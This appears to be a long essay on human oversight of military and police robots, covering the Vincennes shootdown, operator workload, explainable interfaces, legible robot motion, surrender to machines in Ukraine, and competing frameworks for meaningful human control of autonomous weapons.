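On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar data and helps control weapons. Its recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship.

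Published accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little. Puscas blames an overly complex display and too much trust in the system, which discouraged the crew from challenging its identification. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The recordings do not fit either account very well. If the crew had simply accepted the data from Aegis, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing, so excessive trust is an odd explanation. But "rejected" is also misleading, because the correct information was scattered rather than displayed as a single identification that somebody could overrule. Aegis displayed the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare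 them. One operator also reported a military transponder code, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After somebody called the aircraft an "F-14", the crew began to interpret the other reports as consistent with that identification.

The captain knew that he was in a battle, that Iran had fighters at Bandar Abbas and that the aircraft had not responded to radio warnings. He could not see the aircraft and depended on his crew for its altitude and identity. The crew checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed Flight 655, which had taken off nearly half an hour late. They could have learned from their own equipment that the aircraft was climbing, but they would have had to put together several readings while the ship was turning hard and firing its guns.

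General advice to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot crews, but it might have done nothing for the crew of the *Vincennes*, or even made things worse. In both cases, the crews lacked a quick way to check a particular claim.

### How many machines can one person check?

Even a well-trained operator with an excellent screen needs time to check a target. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds and each machine proposes one target a minute. One machine takes up half of the operator's time, and two take up all of it. With three, 180 proposals arrive in an hour and the operator can check only 120. The other 60 are still in the queue at the end of the hour, so a new proposal has to wait half an hour, and by then the target has probably moved. The operator could keep up by cutting each check to 20 seconds, but would notice less in each one.

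Two machines are already too many if proposals arrive irregularly. An operator who is idle for a minute cannot save that minute for a later rush. If proposals arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is

ρ*c* / 2(1 − ρ),

where *c* is the length of a check and ρ is the share of the operator's time that checks take up. With 30-second checks, the wait is 15 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, a minute at 80% and two and a quarter minutes at 90%. As ρ approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit. An operator who must respond quickly therefore needs a good deal of spare time, which may look like waste to whoever sets the staffing levels.

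A check is also likely to take longer than 30 seconds when the machines are in different places. If the operator needs 10 seconds to work out what each new camera view shows, a check takes 40 seconds and the operator has time for only one and a half machines.

If each machine waits for approval, the 60 unchecked proposals are held up, and the army loses time and misses targets. If each machine attacks unless someone objects, all 60 attacks go ahead unchecked. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check a proposal but has only 10 seconds to veto it cannot finish a check in time, even with only one machine.

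The arithmetic also holds only if the thirtieth check is as careful as the first. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, the operator works for an average of 100 minutes between errors, approving everything. That is close to the boring, highly reliable setting in which people are worst at noticing failures. If the machine made a tenth as many errors, the interval would grow to more than 16 hours, or about two shifts.

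Armies want this technology partly because it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, performed as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the saving probably came from automating the search through data, which people did slowly and often badly. But someone who has put a picture together from the data knows where its gaps are. Pfaff says the human role is shifting from assembling the picture to interpreting it. This looks a lot like the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness.

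### Better screens and better training

A good interface can shorten a check without making it less careful. Puscas says it should let an operator observe the system's state, predict its behaviour and direct it. The *Vincennes* crew would have benefited from an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, and the Patriot officer from an unmistakable sign that the system was in automatic mode.

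The US Navy sponsored research on such aids after the *Vincennes*. In one study, eight teams of experienced officers worked through simulated scenarios both with their usual system and with a prototype that added decision support. With the prototype, they needed fewer conversations to clarify what was happening, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These results are encouraging because the participants were experts and the scenarios were difficult. But more defensive action is an advantage only when the threats are real, and the crew of the *Vincennes* also believed they were defending their ship.

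Simplifying a display can hide useful information from operators. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and designers could read this as a reason to remove information. Puscas reports that many specialists think a tidy display often only hides the system's complexity. For example, a single green box around a vehicle is easy to read, but it does not show that the classifier's score was barely above the threshold, or that its second-ranked label was "ambulance".

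Designers can also give supervisors tasks. Puscas mentions proposals to have them search for particular objects, investigate anomalies, or check the system when a message prompts them. Endsley told her that the tasks have to be meaningful. If operators can dismiss a prompt without looking at the target, they will mostly learn to do that.

Operators need training in the machine's weaknesses as well as its controls. Hawley wanted them to develop a *mental model*, a working idea of what the system can do, how it behaves in different places and where it is likely to fail. A Patriot crew, for example, could have practised with aircraft that the computer misclassified as missiles, and so learned when to doubt that label. This training takes much longer than learning the controls, and it has to be repeated when the software changes.

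Some people are better than others at watching a screen for hours, but Puscas notes that even carefully selected and trained supervisors make more errors as time passes. Shorter shifts and fewer machines per person address this more directly than selection or training, but they cost money.

### When explanations help

*Explainable AI* is a field that tries to show why a system produced a particular output. Many tools do this with dashboards or heat maps that highlight parts of an image. Puscas distinguishes explanations given after the event from *transparency*, her term for a display of what the system is doing at the moment. A team reviewing an attack can spend a day on an explanation, while an operator with 30 seconds mostly needs transparency.

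Highlighted images can be very useful to developers. If they look at thousands of them and find that the classifier often relies on mud, they can collect better pictures and retrain it. An operator, however, sees one image at a time. The highlight might cover a van's wheels and roof, which shows that the classifier based its label on the van. But the highlight would probably look much the same whether that label was "military truck" or "bakery van", so it barely helps the operator decide whether the label is right, though it may well make the system seem more thorough.

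An explanation improves an operator's judgement when it points to something the operator can check independently. If a system labels an object "military truck, because of the gun mount behind the cab", the operator can look for the gun mount and will find the error if there is only a ladder. A label such as "military truck, 94% confident" includes no feature to check, and the heat-camera tests showed that such scores can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

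Kahn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a 2025 review of research on automation bias. The most effective designs encouraged people to question the output and verify it for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too mentally demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Reading an explanation also makes each check take longer, so the operator can supervise fewer machines.

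A plan written by software may have no visible feature, such as a gun mount, that a user can check. Pfaff argues that trust then depends almost entirely on how closely the output matches the user's own experience. A persuasive explanation can make this worse, because a commander who already expects an attack from the north will find reasons for a northern attack convincing. It would help more if the software listed the conditions the plan depends on, such as an undamaged bridge, so that someone could send a drone to check.

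Tests that measure only overall accuracy can easily miss the harm that explanations do. In a hypothetical trial, a system proposes 100 targets, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without explanations, an operator accepts 80 of the right targets and 3 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the operator trusts the system more and accepts 88 of the right targets and 8 of the wrong ones. Accuracy, which counts both right targets accepted and wrong targets rejected, rises from 87% to 90%, even though the number of wrongful attacks rises from 3 to 8.

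## What the people facing the machine can understand

A person approached by a robot lacks the operator's screen, manual and training, and may have only seconds to work out how to stay clear of it, obey it, surrender to it or show that they are no threat. To do any of this, they have to guess what the machine will do next and what it, or whoever is controlling it, will detect.

### Legible and predictable motion

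*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, a 2021 survey, cites psychological research showing that people tend to interpret actions as directed at a goal. A drone that turns toward a house therefore looks as if it is going there for a reason.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an onlooker who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if an onlooker who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the motion. Their models assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so the most predictable path is usually the shortest.

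The two can conflict. Suppose a police robot crosses a car park to inspect a car, and a man is standing right beside it. A straight path is what anyone who knew the goal would expect, but until the last few metres the man cannot tell whether the robot is coming for the car or for him. If the robot swings out early toward the far side of the car, he can tell much sooner, although someone who knew the goal would wonder why it took a detour. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same conflict for a robot reaching for one of two adjacent objects, and gives the usual measure of legibility:

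legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

This is the average probability that the onlooker assigns to the true goal, with a weight *f*(*t*) that counts early moments more. Take four moments with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the straight path leads the man to assign 50%, 55%, 70% and 95% to "the car", it scores 0.60. If the curved path leads him to assign 70%, 90%, 95% and 99%, it scores 0.84. (These numbers are invented.)

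Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far their planner could depart from the expected path and tested the results on novices. Legibility rose significantly within the limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's goal. A clear goal also does not make every movement predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) mentions jitter and abrupt replanning, which could make a robot lurch unexpectedly even when a person is certain it is coming for him.

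Designers also have to choose what a robot should signal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots that signal their destination with robots that signal which side they will pass on. Someone walking toward the robot mainly needs to know the passing side.

Most of this research concerns helpful robots and applies only partly to weapons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety, but a person who feels comfortable near an armed robot may stand too close to it. The measure of legibility also assumes that the onlooker has a list of possible goals. A resident who sees a small drone overhead may not know whether it is filming, carrying a grenade or on its way somewhere else. Movement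 shows where a machine is going much better than what it will do there. If a robot's camera is mounted on its gun, the gun points at a person whether the operator is only looking or about to fire.

### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The First Additional Protocol prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes that the attacker's duty to verify targets includes checking whether they have this protection. The protection does little for a person if the attacker's machine cannot recognise that they are surrendering.

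Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that machines will find it hard to recognise surrender, even if they become good at telling soldiers from civilians. A weapon might identify a soldier by detecting body heat next to a radar reflection typical of a rifle. To recognise surrender, it must also detect what the soldier is doing, such as dropping the rifle, leaving cover and raising both hands.

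The signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks a weapon would have to recognise the intention behind them. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting, and to make this so clear that it would be unreasonable to miss it. Others may feign surrender in order to attack, which is a war crime known as perfidy. Sparing everyone with raised hands encourages perfidy, but a weapon that discounts the gesture will kill people who mean it.

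A drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that soldiers who surrender to one when no troops are nearby to collect them might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies could then come to see every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such machines need only do as well as actual soldiers, who sometimes miss or ignore surrenders. A machine that met this standard would be no more likely than a soldier to attack someone who had surrendered, and one that exceeded it would save lives. Sparrow replies that we already expect soldiers to make every reasonable effort to check for surrender, even though they sometimes fall short, and that one could even demand near-perfection from a machine. He does not choose between these standards, but in 2015 he doubted that machines would soon meet even Arkin's.

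The part of this argument about perception is weaker now, because software that tracks a person's limbs is common and vision-language models can read a handwritten sign. The part about intention has weakened less, since correctly detecting raised hands does not show whether the surrender is real. Human soldiers cannot always tell either, so this difficulty counts against machines only if they are worse than soldiers at judging intention.

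Another reply, which Sparrow attributes to the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, is that the person who launches the weapon is responsible. Sparrow accepts this for weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets someone has just observed. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a "long leash" may search for days and strike people nobody has checked. Launching it arguably comes close to denying quarter, the banned practice of fighting so that there are no survivors. Defenders can answer that anti-tank mines are lawful even though they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow says he is still conflicted.

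He also examines several ways round the problem:

- A person could approve every attack, but the weapon would then need a radio link and would lose much of its speed.
- The weapon could attack only people who are firing. They would soon learn to stop when it appeared, which is not perfidy, and it could not attack troops on the move.
- Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Militias would rarely have them, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender to the machine at all.
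- Armies could use such weapons only where surrender is easy to see or hardly ever arises. Tank crews, for example, typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank.

Sparrow thinks the last option is the most promising. It would exclude most fighting in towns.

### Surrenders in Ukraine

Soldiers have now surrendered to robots several times. In the Kharkiv region in mid-2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade hit a Russian dugout with a flying drone and a ground robot carrying anti-tank mines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that a second robot was closing in when two survivors held up a piece of cardboard with "We want to surrender" written on it. The operators, who had orders to strike again, saw the sign and held off. They then flew a small drone down to the men to show them where to go, and the men followed it to Ukrainian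 lines and lay on the ground. The Washington Post (2025), which reviewed the brigade's footage, calls the ground robot remote-controlled. (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) ran a column that put the number of prisoners at 17 and had the robot broadcasting "Surrender or die", but Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* also gives two.)

In January 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russians taking off their gear and lying down beside its armed Droid TW-7.62. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls the robot autonomous but also says it works "under remote supervision". Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers on the Front* describes it as remotely operated, and dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three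 Russians at once* credits the capture to its operator. The robot's software can detect, lock onto and track targets, which probably explains the confusion over its autonomy.

Some soldiers have surrendered without knowing what they faced. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a group of Russians near Huliaipole gave up after hearing a machine gun that was mounted on a robot, and the Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. Ukraine made the largest claim in the autumn of 2026, when it said that an operation involving armed ground robots had led to more than 250 captures. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that people in distant command centres controlled the robots and that a video shows human captors guarding the prisoners.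 CNN could not verify the video or the claim.

People were therefore in control in every case where the reports identify a controller. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise reports that ground robots are still mostly remotely operated and that their autonomy tends to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. The surrenders show that a soldier can surrender to a person through a machine, but they do not answer Sparrow's question of whether a machine can recognise surrender by itself. They also do not show how often surrendering to a remote-controlled robot works, because most of the footage comes from a brigade and a manufacturer, who have little reason to publish a failed attempt.

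The cardboard sign worked because a person watching could read it and call off the strike. Jamming could have cut the link, and the men in the dugout had no way to check whether it was working. If an army used remote-controlled and autonomous versions of the same robot, its enemies could not tell by looking at one whether it would respond to a sign.

### An order from a police robot

For a police robot's spoken order to work, a person has to notice it, realise whom it is for, understand it, believe that it comes from the police and obey in a way that the camera picks up. If each of these five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the order works only 77% of the time. A deaf man or a tourist who does not speak the language may have almost no chance of understanding the words. An officer who shouts "Stop, hands on your head" also gives the deaf man a face and a raised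 palm to interpret, while a robot with only a loudspeaker may give him nothing.

An operator watching on a screen could mistake a failure to understand the robot for resistance. The deaf man may reach into his pocket for a phone to type a message, and the tourist may walk toward the robot to hear it better. A frightened person may freeze or run.

Experiments on obedience to robots give mixed results. In a 2013 study at the University of Manitoba, Derek Cormier and colleagues had either a person or a small humanoid robot tell participants to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious task. Twelve of 14 people continued to the end when the human gave the instructions, compared with six of 13 when the robot did. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen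 it navigate badly.

The samples are small, but the results suggest that people may ignore a robot when its order seems pointless and trust it too much when they are in danger. The experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to an armed police robot, and neither tested what happens when a person cannot hear or understand the order.

Before a robot gives any order, its shape can also affect how people respond. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police dogs have deeply negative associations in some Black communities because of their use against enslaved people and civil rights protesters, so a dog-shaped robot may frighten people the police want to calm. They also describe a robot developed for the Massachusetts State Police that resembles a tank.

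Police could add written text, pictures and several languages, or put a live officer on a video screen. A light that confirms "we can see your hands" would help people know that the police have seen them comply, which they otherwise have to guess. The most useful remedy may be for the operator to wait, repeat the order and try another way of giving it if nobody else is at risk. The law gives officers latitude to use force partly because they may be in danger, and Isaacs and colleagues argue that this reason is much weaker when officers operate a robot from a distance.

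### Readable to whom?

Police usually want a suspect to understand their robot. Armies have conflicting aims, because if people can tell what a drone will attack, civilians can move away from the target, but enemies can hide it or shoot the drone down. Enemies can just as easily exploit rules about when a weapon holds fire. If everyone knows that a weapon will not attack near children, fighters may stay near children.

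*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A planner that can find the motion that best reveals a robot's goal can also search for one that suggests a false goal. Other planners control how much an onlooker can infer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a framework that keeps a robot's behaviour consistent with at most a chosen number of goals, given what the observer can sense.

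A machine can inform civilians without also informing fighters only if the two groups can sense or know different things. This condition is the main obstacle to signals meant only for civilians, because civilians and fighters in the same town have the same senses and mostly the same phones, and a fighter can always ask a neighbour what the message said.

Signals from civilians to the machine have a similar weakness. Sparrow suggests that beacons could protect hospital ships, and perhaps hospitals and churches. The people who run these places usually want everyone to know where they are, so a public signal carries little risk for them. But fighters could carry a beacon too, and a family hiding in a cellar might not want to broadcast its position.

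However, an army doesn't need to keep everything about a weapon secret. It has good reason to publish how to surrender to its robots, because each soldier who surrenders is one fewer to fight. Ukraine can also exchange the soldiers it captures for captured Ukrainians.

A public warning can also help civilians more than it helps the enemy. Suppose a drone sounds a siren 15 seconds before it hits a fuel depot. Someone running at 4 metres a second could get 60 metres away, but the depot cannot move. The defenders would have 15 seconds to shoot the drone down, a risk an attacker might accept if the target were poorly defended. The same siren on a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, would defeat the attack because the radar crew could switch off the transmitter.

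## Meaningful human control

The two Russians with the cardboard sign survived because people were watching through a camera and could call off the strike. Many governments and campaigners want the law to require this kind of human involvement in every attack. They usually call it *meaningful human control*, but after more than a decade of debate they still disagree about what it means.

### From a demand to a list

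The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 asked for a legal duty to keep individual attacks under such control. The British government already said that its weapons would always remain under human control, so the dispute was mostly about the word "meaningful". In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

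Others soon took up the phrase. In 2015 an open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) explain that diplomats liked the idea because it requires no technical knowledge, is ambiguous enough for opponents to keep talking, and shifts discussion from where automation ends and autonomy begins to what people must do.

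Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Geneva talks, supplied some of the missing content. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. They then list four elements:

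- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It works as expected within known limits, avoids catastrophe when it breaks down, and lets its users find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the place where it will operate.
- A person uses their judgement and acts in time, while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
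- Someone is accountable, and knows beforehand that they will face consequences.

Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", so a timer that shuts a drone down after ten minutes might meet the requirement for intervention.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about how much a single human decision may cover. A person must make a legal judgement about each attack, so a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new order, and a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. But they admit nobody has settled where one attack ends. An attack can involve several shots at several objects. Striking five trucks in a column is probably one attack, while striking five trucks in five villages could be one attack or five. Roff and Moyes fear that armies will define "attack" more and more broadly until one order covers a whole region, and they want a control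 requirement partly to prevent this.

They do not say how much of each element is enough. In their view, "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to work that out.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked to the philosophy of free will for a theory of control that designers could use. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control, but loses it during a seizure. The theory does not require a human power that escapes cause and effect, so people can keep control of a task even when they hand part of it to a machine.

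Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that one can trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

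An imaginary drone strike shows how the conditions work. It builds on an example in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood 2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*). An officer wants to destroy every tank in one grid square. The drone recognises tanks by their radar image, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but the officer does not know that it cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. The officer launches it at night, when few people are about. A man is using a bulldozer to clear rubble from the road to a hospital. The drone destroys the bulldozer and kills him.

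One can test tracking by changing a single fact at a time and asking whether the drone would behave differently. If a tank in the square had been a car, the drone would have left it alone, as the officer wanted. But the drone would still have attacked if the tank had been parked beside a crowded shelter, or if its crew had climbed out and raised their hands, because the type of vehicle is the only relevant fact it responds to.

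The officer and the drone together might do better. If the officer had watched the square until the launch and given the drone only three minutes, the officer would have noticed the bulldozer and the shelter, even though the drone could not. Tracking then depends on how recently the officer looked and how much can change in three minutes.

Suppose an engineer at the factory knew about the problem with bulldozers but had never heard of this grid square. The officer knew that crews sometimes repaired the road at night, but the manual mentioned only cars. Together they knew enough to prevent the death, but neither could have prevented it alone, so the strike fails the tracing condition. One more line in the manual could have fixed this, though the drone would still have failed the tracking condition. Conversely, a drone that reliably spared bulldozers might pass at tracking but would fail at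 tracing if everyone who handled it thought the software was responsible for its choices.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail at tracking, because they cannot follow legal reasoning or adjust to everything around them that matters morally. Wood objects that no weapon tracks reasons and that the law does not require it to. He compares the weapon to an office thermostat. The thermostat cannot take into account that a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and must not get cold. But its owner still controls it, and has merely forgotten to change the setting. Similarly, Wood thinks that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land.

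These examples work only because "control" can refer either to a device or to its effects. The people under the bullets care about the effects, and a standard that the gunman meets would do little to protect them. Elsewhere, Wood sets a stricter test, which the gunman would probably fail. It requires users to know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and narrow the possible outcomes.

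### Responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and says the right kind of control is supposed to prevent such gaps. The bulldozer strike could produce one, because the officer can say that nobody mentioned bulldozers and the engineer can say that nobody can test a drone against every vehicle. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that everyone involved might have a sound defence, so a court could convict no one of an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen the target.

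They use a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if the commander can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the order is given and does not occur otherwise. By this test, the officer controlled whether the drone would attack heavy vehicles in the square, but not whether it would attack *only tanks*, because on a similar night the same order could kill a construction worker or nobody. To claim that second kind of control, a commander has to know that the real battlefield matches the one in the plan, which gets harder as the place gets busier.

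One answer is to hold commanders responsible for the decision to launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Susanne Burri, who argues that a conscientious commander uses such weapons only where they can work properly, and that a commander who uses one elsewhere is responsible for the damage. This closes much of the moral gap, since an officer who does not know what a weapon will do can decide not to launch it, but it may not close the legal gap. Roff and Moyes report the view that such a commander would be guilty of recklessness at most, and note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Roff has suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. A handler who neglects an animal's training can be guilty of dereliction of duty even though nobody can predict everything the animal will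 do.

States could also agree to pay for all civilian damage regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this as a substitute for criminal responsibility because compensation repairs harm, whereas criminal law condemns and punishes the person who caused it. A state could do both, and the family of someone killed might care more about compensation than punishment.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, doubt that the responsibility gap exists, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. They are right about the chain, but it shows only that somebody helped to cause the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already pointed out that blaming people who lacked the knowledge or opportunity to prevent harm is unfair and may fail in court.

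### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single formula for human control can suit every weapon. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. Control at that stage may be enough for a fixed target they already know about, but relying on it also permits a weapon to search for hours among civilians who arrived after the planning ended. A rule against all autonomy would prohibit guns that defend ships against missiles, and few people object to those guns. Requiring a supervisor for every weapon would not ensure control either, because attacks may happen too fast for the supervisor to intervene.

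Instead, Amoroso and Tamburrini first identify three roles the person must fill: preventing a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, being someone a court can hold to account, and making the moral decision to take a life. They then propose rules of the form "if the weapon and setting are like this, then people must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers *what* the weapon is for, *where* it operates and *how* it works. The "then" part uses a version of Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control. This table gives their main suggestions.

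| Situation | Least control required |
|---|---|
| Any weapon without an agreed exception | A person chooses each target, perhaps from a list that software suggests |
| Attack on a target that people chose during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack on people where there are no civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | A person approves each target |
| Purely defensive weapon against objects, such as incoming missiles | A supervisor can stop the attack |
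| Weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | Not permitted |

Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making all count in favour of stricter control because they make a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets unless states had agreed internationally to an exception. They contrast this with the ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable by design. The ICRC would permit other autonomous weapons under strict limits, so a new kind of weapon outside both bans would be legal until states restricted it, without the prior agreement that Amoroso and Tamburrini would require.

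Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow one use of the British Brimstone missile but not another. In the first, a person picks out a line of tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, so the person has selected the targets. In the second, the missile searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked, and attacks what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a borderline case but would not allow it, because the missile selects the target. An early version that worked only in this second way did not meet the rules for British forces in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select targets with a laser.

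The scheme fits what is known about predictability, which depends at least as much on the surroundings as on the machine. But it has two practical weaknesses. If exceptions require consensus, one government could block an exception for a defensive gun just because its rival owns many of them. Someone in the field also still has to judge whether the "where" condition holds, and for a ship's gun the answer can change whenever the ship moves.

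### Checklists

Other researchers have tried to turn the standard into steps that a commander or weapons inspector could follow. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) has five main headings: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and setting it up for the task), context control, predictability and accountability. The order matters because awareness of the weapon and the surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. These choices make the effects more predictable, and someone who could predict the effects can fairly be held accountable for them.

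This helps to locate the failure in the bulldozer case, which began with awareness. The officer set limits on place and time that were sensible for someone who thought the drone could recognise tanks. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: people may not know the system well enough, trust it too much, or know too little about the situation on the ground.

Hepworth and colleagues describe a different list from reviews by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Musco Eklund. Its common elements are a trained operator with clear information, a way to intervene with enough time to understand what is happening, a weapon that is predictable and reliable after extensive testing, and accountability from design to retirement.

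The lists have knowledge, predictability and accountability in common. They differ most on intervention after launch, which is a separate element in Ekelhof and Eklund's list but not a heading in Kwik's. It is unclear whether strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. If every item is essential, an ordinary artillery shell does not meet the standard for meaningful human control, because nobody can call it back. If the items can compensate for one another, a very predictable weapon may not need a way to stop it after launch, but then somebody has to decide how predictable it must be. Roff and Moyes ask for a "sufficient" amount of each item and admit that these amounts may be difficult to specify in detail.

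### Three hard cases

#### Approving every strike in seconds

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a target, and that the system had a 10% error rate. At that speed, one operator could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours, and about 100 of them would be mistakes.

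An operator formally approved every attack, so the practice meets a simple rule that a person must be in the loop. It almost certainly fails Roff and Moyes's second premise. It probably fails at tracking too, since facts about a target cannot affect the decision if the operator has no time to discover them. Wood calls software used this way "will-offloading", because people hand their decision over to it and become "meat-robots pressing buttons".

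However, 20 seconds may be enough if a team has already spent two days studying a bridge and its surroundings, and the operator only has to check that nobody is crossing. This is why Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a brief confirmation for targets that people selected during planning. A minimum time per approval would therefore be a poor legal standard by itself, although very short times are a good reason to investigate.

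#### Tight limits and no way to intervene

A commander watches an empty stretch of desert where three enemy tanks are parked. She sends a drone that can attack only tank-sized objects, within one square kilometre, during the next five minutes. After the launch she cannot contact it.

Wood would say that the commander in the desert has meaningful control. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires a competent person only in the policy loop. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision that the commander has already made. Amoroso and Tamburrini generally reject "boxed autonomy" of this kind, but they make an exception if the area and time are so narrow that one can reliably trace the choice of target to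 a person, as might be the case in the desert.

Their answers would differ if she sent the same drone over a town for an hour. Wood would still ask whether she could reasonably foresee the results and had taken proper precautions. If not, he would say that she had controlled the weapon but used it wrongly. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say that she did not have meaningful control. All three would probably condemn the attack, but Wood would rely on other rules to prohibit it, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

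Wood seems right about the desert. A stop button would add little five minutes after a careful look, and a commander who fires a shell can't intervene afterward either. Over the town, the commander's knowledge goes out of date while the drone is still selecting a target, so being able to intervene would matter a great deal.

#### A stop button and no useful information

The supervisor of an air-defence system that fires by itself can stop it at any time, but he has a few seconds to decide and his screen shows only a symbol and the label "missile". Patriot crews in 2003 were in much the same position.

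Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that air-defence systems in general have made the human role both smaller and more complicated.

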